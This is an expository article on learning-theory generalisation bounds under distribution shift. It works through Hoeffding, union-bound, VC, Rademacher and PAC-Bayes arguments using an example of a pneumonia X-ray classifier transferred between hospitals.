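# Finite-sample and asymptotic generalisation bounds under distribution shift

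## What a generalisation bound promises and what distribution shift changes

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on how far a machine-learning model's error on new examples can exceed its error on the finite set of examples it learned from. The classical theory, which goes back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in the early 1970s, assumes that both sets of examples come from the same probability distribution. Distribution shift occurs when they do not. It is common when people train a model in one place and use it in another, and a bound that holds in the first place is not guaranteed to hold in the second.

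Suppose one hospital trains a classifier to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays, and another hospital wants to use it. The input x is an X-ray, and the label y records whether the patient has pneumonia. The mix of X-rays and labels at the training hospital is the source distribution, the mix at the other hospital is the target, and n is the number of labelled X-rays from the source.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports almost exactly this experiment, using 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Each classifier's score was the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, so guessing scores 0.5. The classifier trained on NIH X-rays scored 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695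 at Mount Sinai. The one trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 on new patients there and 0.717 at NIH. Neither did detectably worse in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to detect a small drop.

### Risk, empirical risk and luck

A loss function puts a number on each mistake; for a diagnosis, the simplest choice is 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The risk of a model h is its expected loss on a stated distribution. Its empirical risk is its average loss on a sample. For the source S these are

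$$R_S(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\,[\ell(h(x),y)],\qquad \hat R_S(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(h(x_i),y_i),$$

and $R_T(h)$ is the risk on the target. With the 0-or-1 loss, $R_S(h)$ is the error rate over all the patients the training hospital might ever see. Nobody can compute it. The hospital can compute $\hat R_S(h)$, and a learning method usually searches a hypothesis class (the set of all models it could return) for the model that makes $\hat R_S(h)$ lowest.

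When a model is chosen because it fits a sample best, part of that fit is luck. In the university lecture notes *Statistical Learning Theory*, Sutherland (2025) fits polynomials of rising degree to a few points scattered around a cubic curve. The cubic fit has a mean squared error of 0.23 on the training points and 0.34 on fresh ones. The polynomial of degree 14 has a training error of 0.00 and an error of 778,473 on fresh points.

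Inference from the sample to the distribution relies on the assumption that the n examples are independent draws from the source. Sutherland calls this "definitely not always true" but adopts it, as nearly everyone does. The NIH chest X-ray collection violates it because its 112,120 images come from only 30,805 patients, and two images of one chest carry less information than images of two chests. Zech and colleagues kept each patient's images together when splitting the data, so no patient appears in both the training and test sets, but the training images are still not independent of one another.

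Even with independent draws, the hospital can get an unlucky sample, so a bound comes with a confidence level, 1−δ. Typically, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the sample, the inequality $R_S(h)\le\hat R_S(h)+\varepsilon$ holds for the model h that the method returns. This probability is over training sets, not individual patients. If δ is 0.05 and a thousand hospitals each drew their own n examples from the same source, the inequality would fail at about fifty of them at most, and those hospitals would not know that it had failed.

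### For every distribution, or for this one

Theorists prove two kinds of guarantee, which differ in the order of the quantifiers "for every" and "there is". In a uniform guarantee, for a given sample size n, there is a learning method and a bound ε(n) such that the method's expected excess risk is at most ε(n) for every distribution P. Excess risk is the risk of the returned model minus the lowest risk in the model class. Finite-sample bounds based on the union bound or on the VC dimension of the class are uniform.

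A universal guarantee lets the numbers wait for the distribution. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, study problems in which the class contains models with error as close to zero as one likes. For a rate R, meaning a function that falls to zero, their definition amounts to

$$\exists\,\text{method}\;\;\forall P\;\;\exists\, C,c>0:\quad \mathbb{E}[\text{error}]\le C\,R(cn)\;\text{ for all } n.$$

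Here C and c may depend on P, and the hospital does not know P.

Uniform and universal guarantees both hold at every n and tighten as n grows, so it is a mistake to describe the contrast as one between bounds for small samples and results that improve with more data. They differ in how much we know about the error at a given n. For a hypothetical hospital with 10,000 labelled X-rays, a uniform bound of $2/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.02 for any patient population. A universal bound of $Ce^{-cn}$ with C = 1 is 0.00005 if c is 0.001, but 0.90 if c is 0.00001. The theorem gives no way to find out which value applies, so the hospital can't tell from it how large n must be for the bound to be small on its own distribution.

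Sutherland (2025) makes the same complaint in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes* about results that amount to "eventually it works": they don't determine the error at n = 1,000, or how much it changes as n grows from 1,000 to 1,000,000. A rate is more useful. If error falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$, four times the data should roughly halve it, at least for reasonably large n. But a rate still doesn't determine the error at any particular n. Explicit bounds apply at every n, but may be too loose to be useful. For example, a bound showing that an error rate exceeds the best possible one by less than four is uninformative, because the difference can never be more than one.

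The case for giving up known constants is that a hospital has only one distribution, whereas a uniform bound has to cover the worst distribution at each n, which may differ between n = 100 and n = 10,000. Bousquet and colleagues describe the uniform bound as the upper envelope of all learning curves, where a learning curve is expected error as a function of n. Every curve can fall exponentially while the envelope falls only like 1/n. They remark that observing the envelope would require measuring curves for many distributions and keeping only the worst error at each n. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, start from the same objection and extend the theory to classes that contain no near-perfect model.

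Impossibility proofs also change. According to *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026), proving that a universal rate is the best possible requires constructing a single distribution that stays bad at infinitely many n. A uniform lower bound, by contrast, can use a different distribution for each n. A learner may not have to choose between universal and uniform guarantees. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (2026) examines whether the two are compatible for regression with squared loss when each is achievable.

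### How two hospitals can differ

A guarantee "for every distribution" holds for any P, provided that the training examples and the new patients both come from P. It therefore does not cover a target distribution that differs from P.

The joint distribution factors as $P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$, and either factor can change between hospitals. Under covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. The target hospital sees a different mix of patients, but a given X-ray implies the same probability of pneumonia at both hospitals. A change in $P(y\mid x)$, the relation between input and label, is called concept shift or conditional shift.

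Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, translate this into clinical terms. Differences in age, diet or ethnicity produce what they call population shift, which corresponds roughly to covariate shift. Differences in annotation policy or annotators' experience produce annotation shift, in which the same image tends to get a different label. They see no clear remedy for annotation shift other than recalibrating the labels or annotating again. Annotation shift could easily have arisen in the pneumonia data, because each source labelled its images differently. NIH's labels came from a proprietary language-processing system with handcrafted rules, Mount Sinai's from a program that Zech and colleagues trained on 405 radiology reports, and Indiana's from human curators.

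A change in how common a disease is can change the probability that a patient with a given X-ray has it. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's. If a shadow on the lung were ten times as likely with pneumonia as without it at both hospitals, then by Bayes' rule a patient with that shadow would have pneumonia with probability 84% at Mount Sinai and 11% at NIH. This is not covariate shift, because P(y|x) differs between the hospitals for the same X-ray.

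Differences between scanners are harder to classify. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists differences in scanners and protocols among the common causes of covariate shift. Castro and colleagues classify them separately, as acquisition shift, because the same anatomy now produces a different image. Their caution seems right, because if a blurrier scanner produces the same image for a healthy lung and a diseased one, the probability of disease given that image is no longer what it was before.

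Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, state that pure covariate shift cannot be verified statistically when only the source data has labels. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) takes almost all real shifts to be an unknown mixture of changes in inputs, in labels and in the relation between them. The mixture seems to vary with the kind of data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes input shifts as prevalent in computer vision, where people label different images consistently, and changes in the relation between inputs and labels as prevalent in tabular data, where important variables are often missing.

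*Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) provides some direct evidence from social science. It analyses 680 studies at 65 sites, from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same experiments. Prediction intervals that corrected for observed differences in the participants, such as age, gender and education, still missed the other site's result too often. Yet on the paper's own standardised scales, the remaining conditional shift was often smaller than the covariate shift, so the observed shift gave a usable upper bound on the unobserved one. The paper limits this finding to sites that try to do the same thing, which would probably not include two hospitals with different labelling rules.

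Covariate shift alone does not carry a guarantee across, either. If the target hospital treats children and the source hospital never did, the source data contain no information about children. Overlap rules this out: every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. The density ratio, with its largest value β, measures how thin the overlap gets:

$$w(x)=\frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)},\qquad \beta=\max_x w(x).$$

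If patients over eighty make up 5% of the source and 20% of the target, and nothing else differs, w is 4 for them and 0.84 for everyone else, and β is 4. Under covariate shift with overlap, weighting each source example by its w turns an average over the source into an estimate of the target risk.

Jin and colleagues mention that w can be estimated by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input a probability g of coming from the target, the ratio is g/(1−g). This could be a problem for the pneumonia data. Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise the hospital from the X-ray alone, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. A g of 0.9995 means a ratio of about 2,000. Some of the influential image features, such as the markers for left and right, had nothing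 to do with lungs. Whether two hospitals overlap therefore depends on what counts as the input, since they may overlap well in age and anatomy but hardly at all in pixels.

### The sampling part and the shift part

The training hospital knows $\hat R_S(h)$, and the other hospital wants $R_T(h)$. The gap splits exactly in two:

$$R_T(h)-\hat R_S(h)=\underbrace{R_S(h)-\hat R_S(h)}_{\text{sampling part}}+\underbrace{R_T(h)-R_S(h)}_{\text{shift part}}.$$

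More source data shrinks the sampling part of the error but, for a given model, doesn't change the shift part. Suppose a trained model errs on 12% of source patients and 20% of target patients. When measured on 100 fresh source patients, its error rate has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points, so chance and the 8-point shift both matter if we use that rate to predict the error rate on target patients. With 10,000 source patients, the standard error falls to 0.32 points, and nearly all the remaining error in the prediction comes from the shift.

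Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2022), in *Calibrated inference*, make the same split for the mean of a sample and distinguish three regimes. If the sampling error is much larger than the shift, ordinary confidence intervals are adequate. If the two are of similar size, the intervals need widening, and they show how to estimate the widening factor when the shift is random and has no preferred direction. If the shift is of a higher order than $1/\sqrt{n}$, the factor must grow without limit as $n$ grows. Any shift of constant size falls in this regime. For example, a hospital that keeps collecting its own data gets a narrower and narrower interval, but that interval may be centred on the wrong value for a neighbouring hospital.

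The words "for a given model" matter because with more data the hospital would train a different model, whose target risk could be lower. For example, the new model might have seen enough patients over eighty to do well on them. But the hospital cannot learn from source data how the relation between X-ray and disease differs elsewhere.

The shift part can also be close to zero, or negative if the target patients are easier to classify. *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records* studied two Boston hospitals. A model from Beth Israel Deaconess did about as well at Mass General as in cross-validation, but transfer in the other direction worked significantly less well. Losses seem more common, since *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, reports some decline on outside data for all six models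 it covers.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) divides the shift part further, by cause. Write $Z_S(x)$ and $Z_T(x)$ for the model's average loss on input x at the source and at the target. Then

$$R_T-R_S=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_T[Z_S]-\mathbb{E}_S[Z_S]}_{\text{new mix of inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_T[Z_T-Z_S]}_{\text{changed relation}}.$$

The formula requires overlap, because $Z_S(x)$ is undefined for an input that never occurs in the source. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) avoids this problem by comparing the two relations only on inputs common to the source and target, and accounting for the rest in separate terms. One example is a model that predicts employment from census data, with an accuracy of 70% in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. If Maryland only has more people from groups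 that were already hard to predict, reweighting the West Virginia data may help. If people with the same recorded characteristics have different chances of a job in Maryland, or if Maryland has groups that West Virginia lacks, improving the model may require new data.

Breitholtz and Johansson find that most bounds on target risk contain the empirical source risk, a measure of shift and a term for sampling error. Some bounds add the last two terms and others multiply them. When they are multiplied, a large shift magnifies any looseness in the sampling term.

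Large-sample theory treats the sampling part in three ways. The first gives rates for a single distribution, such as those of Bousquet and colleagues, which describe how fast a method's expected error falls but do not specify the constants. The second keeps the number of parameters fixed while n goes to infinity. The central limit theorem then gives the spread of the estimates around their limit, with constants that one can estimate from the data. Under a fixed shift, only the shift part remains in this limit. The third lets the number of parameters grow in proportion to the number of examples. The sampling part then generally does not vanish, because the number of parameters to estimate keeps growing with the data.

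## Finite-sample proofs: the union bound, VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

We assume for now that the new patients come from the same hospital as the training patients, so the shift part of the gap is zero and only the sampling part, $R_S(h)-\hat R_S(h)$, remains. The classical proofs bound this part for a single fixed classifier, then widen the bound to account for the classifier being chosen using the training data. The loss is 0-or-1 unless stated otherwise.

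### One classifier, fixed in advance

If the hospital fixes a classifier h before it collects the sample, the error on that sample is an average of n independent zeros and ones with mean $R_S(h)$. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that such an average falls far below its mean:

$$P\big(R_S(h)-\hat R_S(h)\ge\varepsilon\big)\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Van Erven (2014), in *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial*, derives it by a method named after Cramér and Chernoff. Let $Z_i$ be the risk minus the loss on example i, and take any η > 0. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative random quantity exceeds a times its mean with probability at most 1/a. Applied to the exponential of the sum, it gives

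$$P\Big(\sum_i Z_i\ge n\varepsilon\Big)\le e^{-\eta n\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\eta\sum_i Z_i}\Big]=e^{-\eta n\varepsilon}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\eta Z_1}\big]\Big)^n\le e^{-\eta n\varepsilon+n\eta^2/8}.$$

The equality holds because the examples are independent. The last step uses Hoeffding's lemma, which gives $\mathbb{E}[e^{\eta Z}]\le e^{\eta^2/8}$ for any variable $Z$ that has mean zero and takes values in a range of length one. Setting η = 4ε minimises the right-hand side and gives the inequality.

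To cover errors in both directions, we allow each a failure probability of δ/2. With probability at least 1−δ, the training error is then within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the risk. At 95% confidence and n = 10,000 this margin is 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. The central limit theorem would suggest about 0.6 points for a classifier that errs on 12% of patients. Hoeffding's inequality is wider partly because it allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs at an error rate of 50%. Bernstein's inequality uses the actual variance and gives 0.9 points, but the hospital would have to know or bound that variance.

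The formula does not depend on the classifier, so a network with a billion parameters gets the same 1.4 points as a rule with one threshold. This is why people test models on examples they kept out of training.

### A classifier chosen after seeing the data

The same inequality does not directly apply to the classifier that training returns. As Sutherland points out, that classifier depends on the whole sample, so its losses on the individual training examples are no longer independent. In the extreme case, the class contains every possible function. For any sample, one of these functions labels every training example correctly and everything else incorrectly, so its training error is 0 and its risk can be 1.

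This does not contradict Hoeffding's inequality. For each fixed function, the error on a random sample is rarely far below the true error. But the exceptional samples differ between functions, and a large enough class contains, for every sample, some function whose error on that sample is far below its true error.

In a less extreme case, suppose a million classifiers each guess at random, so that every one has a risk of 50%. On 10,000 examples, the training error of each has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and the lowest training error among the million is typically about 47.6%. This is 2.4 points below the risk, well outside the 1.4-point margin that holds with 95% probability for each classifier individually.

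### The union bound over a finite class

The usual remedy is to prove uniform convergence, meaning that training error and risk are close for all the classifiers at once. The bound then holds for the classifier the method returns, however the method chose it.

If the class has K members, the union bound adds up their chances of failure. Each fails with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, so the chance that any of them fails is at most $2Ke^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to δ gives, for every h in the class,

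$$|R_S(h)-\hat R_S(h)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\log K+\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For a million classifiers and n = 10,000, the margin at 95% confidence is 0.030. This is little more than double the margin for a single classifier, because the margin depends on K only through its logarithm. The same formula applies to a reused test set. A hospital that compares 100 finished models on the same 10,000 fresh X-rays should allow a margin of 2.0 percentage points, instead of the 1.4 for a single model.

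Uniform convergence also bounds the excess risk of the classifier with the lowest training error. Training error can understate that classifier's risk and overstate the risk of the best classifier in the class, so the two errors add. Sutherland proves a bound of $\sqrt{2\log((K+1)/\delta)/n}$, which is 0.058 for the million classifiers.

Any class that a computer can store is finite, so in principle the argument already covers neural networks. Sutherland applies it to a network of 100 megabytes. There are $2^{800{,}000{,}000}$ possible files of that size, so log K is about 554 million. The hospital would need about 28 billion examples to guarantee an excess risk below 20 points with a probability of only 50%.

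### Infinite classes and the second sample

For a class with infinitely many members, such as all linear classifiers on ten measurements, log K is infinite and the bound is useless. But there are only $2^n$ ways to label n examples yes or no, so an infinite class behaves like a finite one on any one sample. The union bound still can't be applied directly to these label patterns, because the risk $R_S(h)$ depends on the whole distribution, and two classifiers that agree on every training example can have different risks.

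Vapnik and Chervonenkis got round this by replacing the risk with the error on a second, imaginary sample of n examples, often called a ghost sample. Write $\hat R'_S(h)$ for the error on it. If some classifier has a risk at least t above its training error, then its error on the ghost sample will probably be close to its risk, and so at least t/2 above its training error. For $nt^2\ge 2$, Chebyshev's inequality makes "probably" at least one half, and therefore

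$$P\Big(\sup_h\,[R_S(h)-\hat R_S(h)]\ge t\Big)\le 2\,P\Big(\sup_h\,[\hat R'_S(h)-\hat R_S(h)]\ge t/2\Big).$$

This step is called symmetrisation. The right-hand side involves only 2n examples, so classifiers that agree on all of them count as one. The growth function Γ(m) is the largest number of label patterns that the class can produce on any m points, so there are at most Γ(2n) cases.

Now pair each training example with a ghost example and toss a coin to decide whether to swap them. All the examples come from the same distribution, so swapping does not change any probability. For a fixed label pattern, the difference between the two errors becomes an average of n independent terms between −1 and 1, each with a random sign. By Hoeffding's inequality it reaches t/2 with probability at most $e^{-nt^2/8}$. A union bound over the patterns gives

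$$P\Big(\sup_h\,[R_S(h)-\hat R_S(h)]\ge t\Big)\le 2\,\Gamma(2n)\,e^{-nt^2/8}.$$

The hospital never has to collect the second sample, which exists only in the proof.

The bound is vacuous if Γ(2n) = $2^{2n}$, so its usefulness depends on how fast the growth function grows. A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way, and its VC dimension d is the size of the largest set it can shatter. Thresholds on a line, which label a point positive if it lies above some value, can shatter one point but not two, because they can't label the lower point positive and the higher one negative. Sutherland (2025), in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*, shows that linear classifiers on k inputs have a VC dimension of k+1, so d is 11 for ten measurements. The VC dimension can differ from the number of parameters. For example, the functions sign(sin(tx)) have a single parameter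 t but an infinite VC dimension.

The Sauer–Shelah lemma says that beyond d points the growth function is only polynomial:

$$\Gamma(m)\le\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{m}{i}\le\Big(\frac{em}{d}\Big)^d\quad\text{for } m\ge d.$$

Vapnik and Chervonenkis first proved the Sauer–Shelah lemma, and others rediscovered it several times. According to lecture notes from the University at Buffalo, Sauer said that Paul Erdős had posed the problem.

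Sutherland's proof derives the lemma from a stronger statement: on any finite set of points, the number of label patterns a class produces is at most the number of subsets it shatters. This is proved by induction on the number of patterns. If there is more than one pattern, some point x receives both labels, and x splits the class into the members that label it positive and those that label it negative. Each half produces fewer patterns than the whole class, so the statement holds for each half. The whole class shatters every subset that either half shatters. If both halves shatter a subset T, the whole class also shatters T together with x, which neither half can shatter alone. The whole class therefore shatters at least as many subsets as the two halves' counts combined, and so at least as many as it has patterns. No shattered subset has more than d points, so counting the subsets of at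 most d points gives the lemma.

For d = 11 and a double sample of 20,000 points, the lemma allows at most about $10^{41}$ of the $10^{6021}$ possible label patterns.

### The VC bound in numbers

Putting the lemma into the symmetrisation inequality gives the VC bound. Published versions differ in their constants. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, use this one as a step towards a bound for shifted data: with probability at least 1−δ, for every h in the class,

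$$R_S(h)\le\hat R_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{4}{n}\Big(d\log\frac{2en}{d}+\log\frac{4}{\delta}\Big)}.$$

For linear classifiers on ten measurements, with n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.20. A training error of 12% then guarantees a risk below 32%, a bound too loose to be much help to a hospital.

A linear classifier that takes every pixel of a 245-by-245 image as an input has a VC dimension of roughly 60,000. With d = 60,000 and n = 1,000,000, the margin is 1.04. Even with no training errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 104%, so it is vacuous. The confidence level barely affects the margin, since log(4/δ) contributes 4.4 to a bracket of about 270,000.

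The bound improves a good deal when training error is very low, because an error rate near zero fluctuates less than one near 50%. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved a version that divides the gap by the square root of the risk. When a classifier makes no training errors, it gives

$$R_S(h)\le\frac{4}{n}\Big(\log\Gamma(2n)+\log\frac{4}{\delta}\Big).$$

This is the square of the earlier margin, so for the ten measurements 0.20 becomes 0.039. Squaring 1.04 doesn't help.

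### Rademacher complexity

The growth function takes the worst possible set of points. Rademacher complexity starts from the same ghost sample but keeps the points that actually occurred. The derivation in Sutherland (2025), in *Rademacher Complexity*, begins with the average of the largest gap in the class. Replacing the risk by the error on a ghost sample can only increase this average, because a search that sees a particular ghost sample can exploit its quirks. Swapping pairs at random again introduces signs $\sigma_i$, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Separating the two samples then leaves two identical terms, so that

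$$\mathbb{E}\sup_h\,[R_S(h)-\hat R_S(h)]\le 2\,\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{Rad}_S],\qquad \mathrm{Rad}_S=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\sup_h\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\ell(h(x_i),y_i).$$

To turn the average into a guarantee for one sample, the proof uses McDiarmid's inequality, an extension of Hoeffding's to functions other than averages. It applies because replacing one example changes the largest gap by at most 1/n. With probability at least 1−δ, for every h,

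$$R_S(h)\le\hat R_S(h)+2\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Rad}_S]+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The hospital doesn't know $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Rad}_S]$, but it can use the value for its own sample if it accepts a slightly looser bound. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) gives a version in which the last term is three times as large. At n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, that term rises from 0.012 to 0.037.

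For the 0-or-1 loss, $\mathrm{Rad}_S$ measures how well the class can fit random labels. If coin tosses replace the real labels, $\mathrm{Rad}_S$ is one half minus the lowest error rate that any classifier in the class achieves, averaged over the tosses. If that average is 45%, $\mathrm{Rad}_S$ is 0.05 and contributes 0.10 to the bound. If the class can fit any labels perfectly, $\mathrm{Rad}_S$ is 0.5 and the bound is vacuous. The calculation needs the true minimum error. A training method that stops at a worse fit underestimates $\mathrm{Rad}_S$, so the result is not a valid bound.

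The Rademacher bound depends on the data because the sample limits how many label patterns the class can produce. Suppose a class can label any set of X-rays in every possible way, so d is infinite, but the source produces only 100 distinct images. The class then has at most $2^{100}$ label patterns on the sample, however large n is. At n = 10,000 the Rademacher bound gives a margin of about 0.13, while the VC bound is vacuous.

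A more realistic case is a linear model whose weight vector has length at most B, on inputs of length at most C. Sutherland shows that $\mathrm{Rad}_S$ for the model's outputs is then at most $BC/\sqrt n$, regardless of the inputs' dimension. For logistic loss, a smooth substitute for counting errors, the expected excess risk is at most $2BC/\sqrt n$, or 0.02 when B and C are 1 and n is 10,000. Because this bound is on logistic loss rather than the error rate, it isn't directly comparable with the 0.20 above.

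The VC bound follows from the Rademacher bound if we discard this information. When a class produces N label patterns on a sample, $\mathrm{Rad}_S\le\sqrt{\log N/(2n)}$. Replacing N by Γ(n), and Γ(n) by the Sauer–Shelah limit, bounds the average largest gap by

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d\,(\log(n/d)+1)}{n}}.$$

Adding the McDiarmid term gives a third set of constants for what is essentially the same theorem.

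| Margin at 95% confidence | d = 11, n = 10,000 | d = 60,000, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetrisation with the simple constants derived earlier | 0.28 | 1.47 |
| Form used by Ben-David and colleagues | 0.20 | 1.04 |
| Route through Rademacher complexity | 0.14 | 0.68 |

Whether a bound is vacuous can therefore depend on the proof used. The bound of 0.68 is below 1, but an error rate of 68% would still be worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

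Shafer (2021), in *Rademacher Complexity*, describes the Rademacher approach as an average-case analysis and the VC approach as a worst-case one. The average is over samples from the source. Brown University's *Rademacher Complexity* adds that uniform convergence need only hold for the distribution that produced the training set, and that tight estimates are needed only for functions near the best one. Local Rademacher complexity therefore measures only the functions whose losses have small variance. Under favourable noise conditions, it gives rates between $1/\sqrt n$ and $1/n$.

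### Copies and independent classifiers

All of these margins except the Rademacher bound itself rely on a union bound, which is looser when the classifiers fail on the same samples. Suppose each of K classifiers has probability p of violating its own bound. If all K are copies of one classifier, they fail together, and the probability that at least one fails is p. If they fail independently, it is $1-(1-p)^K$. The union bound gives Kp in both cases.

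Suppose each of K = 1,000,000 classifiers fails with probability p = 0.00000005, so that the union bound Kp is 5%. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least one classifier fails is 4.88%, so the bound is nearly exact. That probability falls to p if the classifiers are all copies of one another, and the bound is then a million times too large. Bottou (2014), in *Making Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds accurate*, explains the nearly exact case by noting that the overstatement is at most the sum, over all pairs of classifiers, of the probability that both fail. For independent failures this sum is about $K^2p^2/2$, here 0.12 percentage points.

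For the union bound to be nearly tight, independent failures must also be rare. If 100 classifiers each fail independently with probability 0.05, the bound is 5, while the true probability that at least one fails is 99.4%. The looseness does little harm here, because no useful guarantee was available anyway.

The union bound is less loose when measured by the margin. A million copies of one classifier need a margin of only 0.014, the same as a single classifier, but the union bound gives 0.030, roughly double. A million independent guessers need about 0.027, by a normal approximation, so the union bound is only slightly too large for them. The excess is much greater for the 100-megabyte network, where log K is in the hundreds of millions.

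Most real classes contain many classifiers that are nearly identical. Sutherland notes that if one weight of a network changes by 0.00001, the union bound treats the result as an entirely separate classifier, although its errors will be almost the same. Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) give this as the reason for replacing the number of classifiers with a better measure of richness. The growth function only partly solves the problem, because it counts classifiers as one only if they agree on all 20,000 points of a double sample, so two that differ on a single point still count separately. Bottou measured how much the errors of retrained digit-recognition networks overlapped and found much more overlap than there would be if the errors were independent.

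### Covering and chaining

A covering argument also groups classifiers that are nearly identical. We choose a smaller set of representatives so that every classifier in the class is close to one of them, apply the union bound only to the representatives, and add an allowance for the distance between each classifier and its representative. The covering number is the smallest number of representatives needed.

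Bottou works this out for a fixed dataset split at random into a training half and a test half, with n examples each. If one classifier is right and the other wrong on at most c of the 2n examples, their gaps between training and test error differ by at most c/n. So if every classifier in the class is this close to one of N representatives, the union bound needs to include only the representatives, and the margin grows by c/n.

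Suppose a million classifiers fall into 100 groups, and each classifier differs from its group's representative on at most 20 of 20,000 examples. A union bound over all million classifiers gives a margin of 0.059 between training and test error, larger than the earlier 0.030 because both errors now fluctuate. A union bound over only the 100 representatives gives 0.041, and allowing for the differences within groups adds 0.002, for a total of 0.043.

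Choosing the distance involves a trade-off, since a larger distance means fewer representatives but a larger allowance. Chaining avoids the choice by using covers at every scale. It links each classifier to a representative in the finest cover, that representative to one in the next coarser cover, and so on. A union bound then controls the links at each scale. There are many links between fine covers, but the two classifiers in each link disagree on very few examples, so the difference between their errors fluctuates very little and needs only a small margin.

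Adding up the margins gives Dudley's entropy bound,

$$\mathrm{Rad}_S\le\frac{C}{\sqrt n}\int_0^1\sqrt{\log N(t)}\,dt,$$

where N(t) is the number of representatives needed when classifiers may disagree with them on a fraction $t^2$ of the sample, and C is a fixed constant. David Haussler proved that for a class of VC dimension d, log N(t) grows only like d log(1/t) as t shrinks, whatever the sample size. The integral is then at most a constant times $\sqrt d$, and $\mathrm{Rad}_S$ at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$.

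So chaining removes the logarithm of n from the VC bound. For d = 11 and n = 10,000, that logarithm had widened the margin by a factor of about 2.8. The hospital's margin may still not shrink, because at this sample size the constant in the new bound can easily widen it by more than the logarithm did.

### Unequal weights and PAC-Bayes

The union bound doesn't have to divide the failure probability equally. Before seeing the data, the hospital can give each classifier a weight π(h), with the weights adding up to 1, and allow it a failure probability of π(h)δ. The total is still δ, and with probability at least 1−δ every classifier satisfies

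$$R_S(h)\le\hat R_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\pi(h))+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Suppose one of a million classifiers gets half the weight because doctors already trust it, and the others share the rest equally. At n = 10,000, the trusted classifier has a margin of 0.014 and each of the others has a margin of 0.0296. With equal weights, every margin would be 0.0290. A good guess therefore roughly halves the margin, while a bad one widens it by about 2%. The hospital must make the guess before seeing the data, because putting all the weight on whichever classifier did best would repeat the original mistake.

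PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to continuous classes. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) traces them to John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson's analysis of a Bayesian estimator and to the first bounds that David McAllester proved. The weights become a distribution P over classifiers, called the prior, which the hospital fixes before seeing the data. In place of a single classifier, the method returns a distribution Q, called the posterior, and draws a classifier from it at random. For any λ > 0 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1−δ, every Q satisfies

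$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[R_S(h)]\le\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\hat R_S(h)]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda}{8n}.$$

Leroux and colleagues attribute this form to Olivier Catoni. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\log\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}$, measures how far Q is from P. Although P is called the prior and Q the posterior, P need not describe anyone's beliefs, and Q need not come from Bayes' rule.

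The proof resembles that of Hoeffding's inequality. For each fixed h, the exponential of $\lambda(R_S(h)-\hat R_S(h))-\lambda^2/(8n)$ has mean at most 1 over samples. Because P does not depend on the sample, the average of this exponential over P also has mean at most 1, so by Markov's inequality that average exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Changing from an average over P to one over Q adds the KL term, by Jensen's inequality (the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials). A single use of Markov's inequality on the weighted average replaces the sum over classifiers, which is why van Erven calls PAC-Bayes a continuous union bound.

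If Q puts all its weight on one classifier, KL is log(1/π(h)) and the result is again a weighted union bound. With the best λ, the last two terms add up to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The best λ depends on Q and therefore on the data, which the theorem does not allow. Van Erven solves this by applying an ordinary union bound over a grid of values of λ, which adds a term that grows only like log log n.

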